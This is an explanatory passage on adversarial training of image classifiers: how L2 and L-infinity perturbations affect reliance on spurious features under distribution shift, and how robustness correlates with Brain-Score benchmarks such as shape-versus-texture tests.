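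Adversarial training could make a network less robust to a shift that breaks a spurious correlation. If most waterbirds in a training set appear over water, for example, the bird is the core feature and the background is a spurious one. Earlier work found that adversarial training with $L_2$ attacks makes networks rely more on spurious features, and that training with $L_\infty$ attacks does so when the spurious feature has a larger scale. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, examine when this happens. They train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. Then they test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

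A small example shows why the norm matters. Suppose the core feature averages 2 in one class and −2 in the other, and the spurious feature averages 1 and −1 in examples that follow the usual pattern. An $L_\infty$ attack of size 0.2 moves both features by 0.2 towards the wrong class. The core feature loses 10% of its strength and the spurious one 20%, which pushes the second classifier to rely more on the core feature. If the spurious feature averaged 4 instead, it would lose only 5%, and the effect would reverse. An $L_2$ attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The first classifier gives the core feature more weight relative to its strength because that feature is always reliable, so the attack weakens the core feature by a larger fraction.

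Wang and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. When the spurious feature was easier to separate and strongly tied to the label, perturbations under either norm could lower accuracy on the shifted data. $L_\infty$ perturbations could raise it if the spurious correlation was only moderate, or if the core feature was easier to learn. Standard adversarial training, which computes new perturbations at every step, gave matching results. The experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two numbers per example. Nobody knows how to measure how separable the bird and the background are in a real photograph, so a developer can't yet use the result to predict the effect on a particular network.

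*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the robust accuracy of 118 image networks under AutoAttack with their scores on 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that measures how closely networks resemble biological vision. The attacks were small, between 0.25/255 and 1/255, so that accuracy would vary between networks instead of falling to zero for all of them. One group of benchmarks tests performance under distortions such as reduced contrast and on data from outside the training distribution. The average score on this group explained at most 27% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.52), and the relationship was not statistically significant for the largest attacks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13%, and average similarity to human behaviour about 7%.

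Individual benchmarks correlated with adversarial robustness much more strongly than these averages suggest. Tests that show a network an object with the shape of one class and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, were among the strongest. Networks that classified these images by shape tended to be more robust to attacks. This fits the frequency account, since fine texture is mostly high-frequency, but it doesn't show that teaching a network to use shape would make it robust, because adversarial training could produce both traits. With attacks this small, part of the correlation may also reflect clean accuracy, since a network has to classify an image correctly before an attack can change the result.
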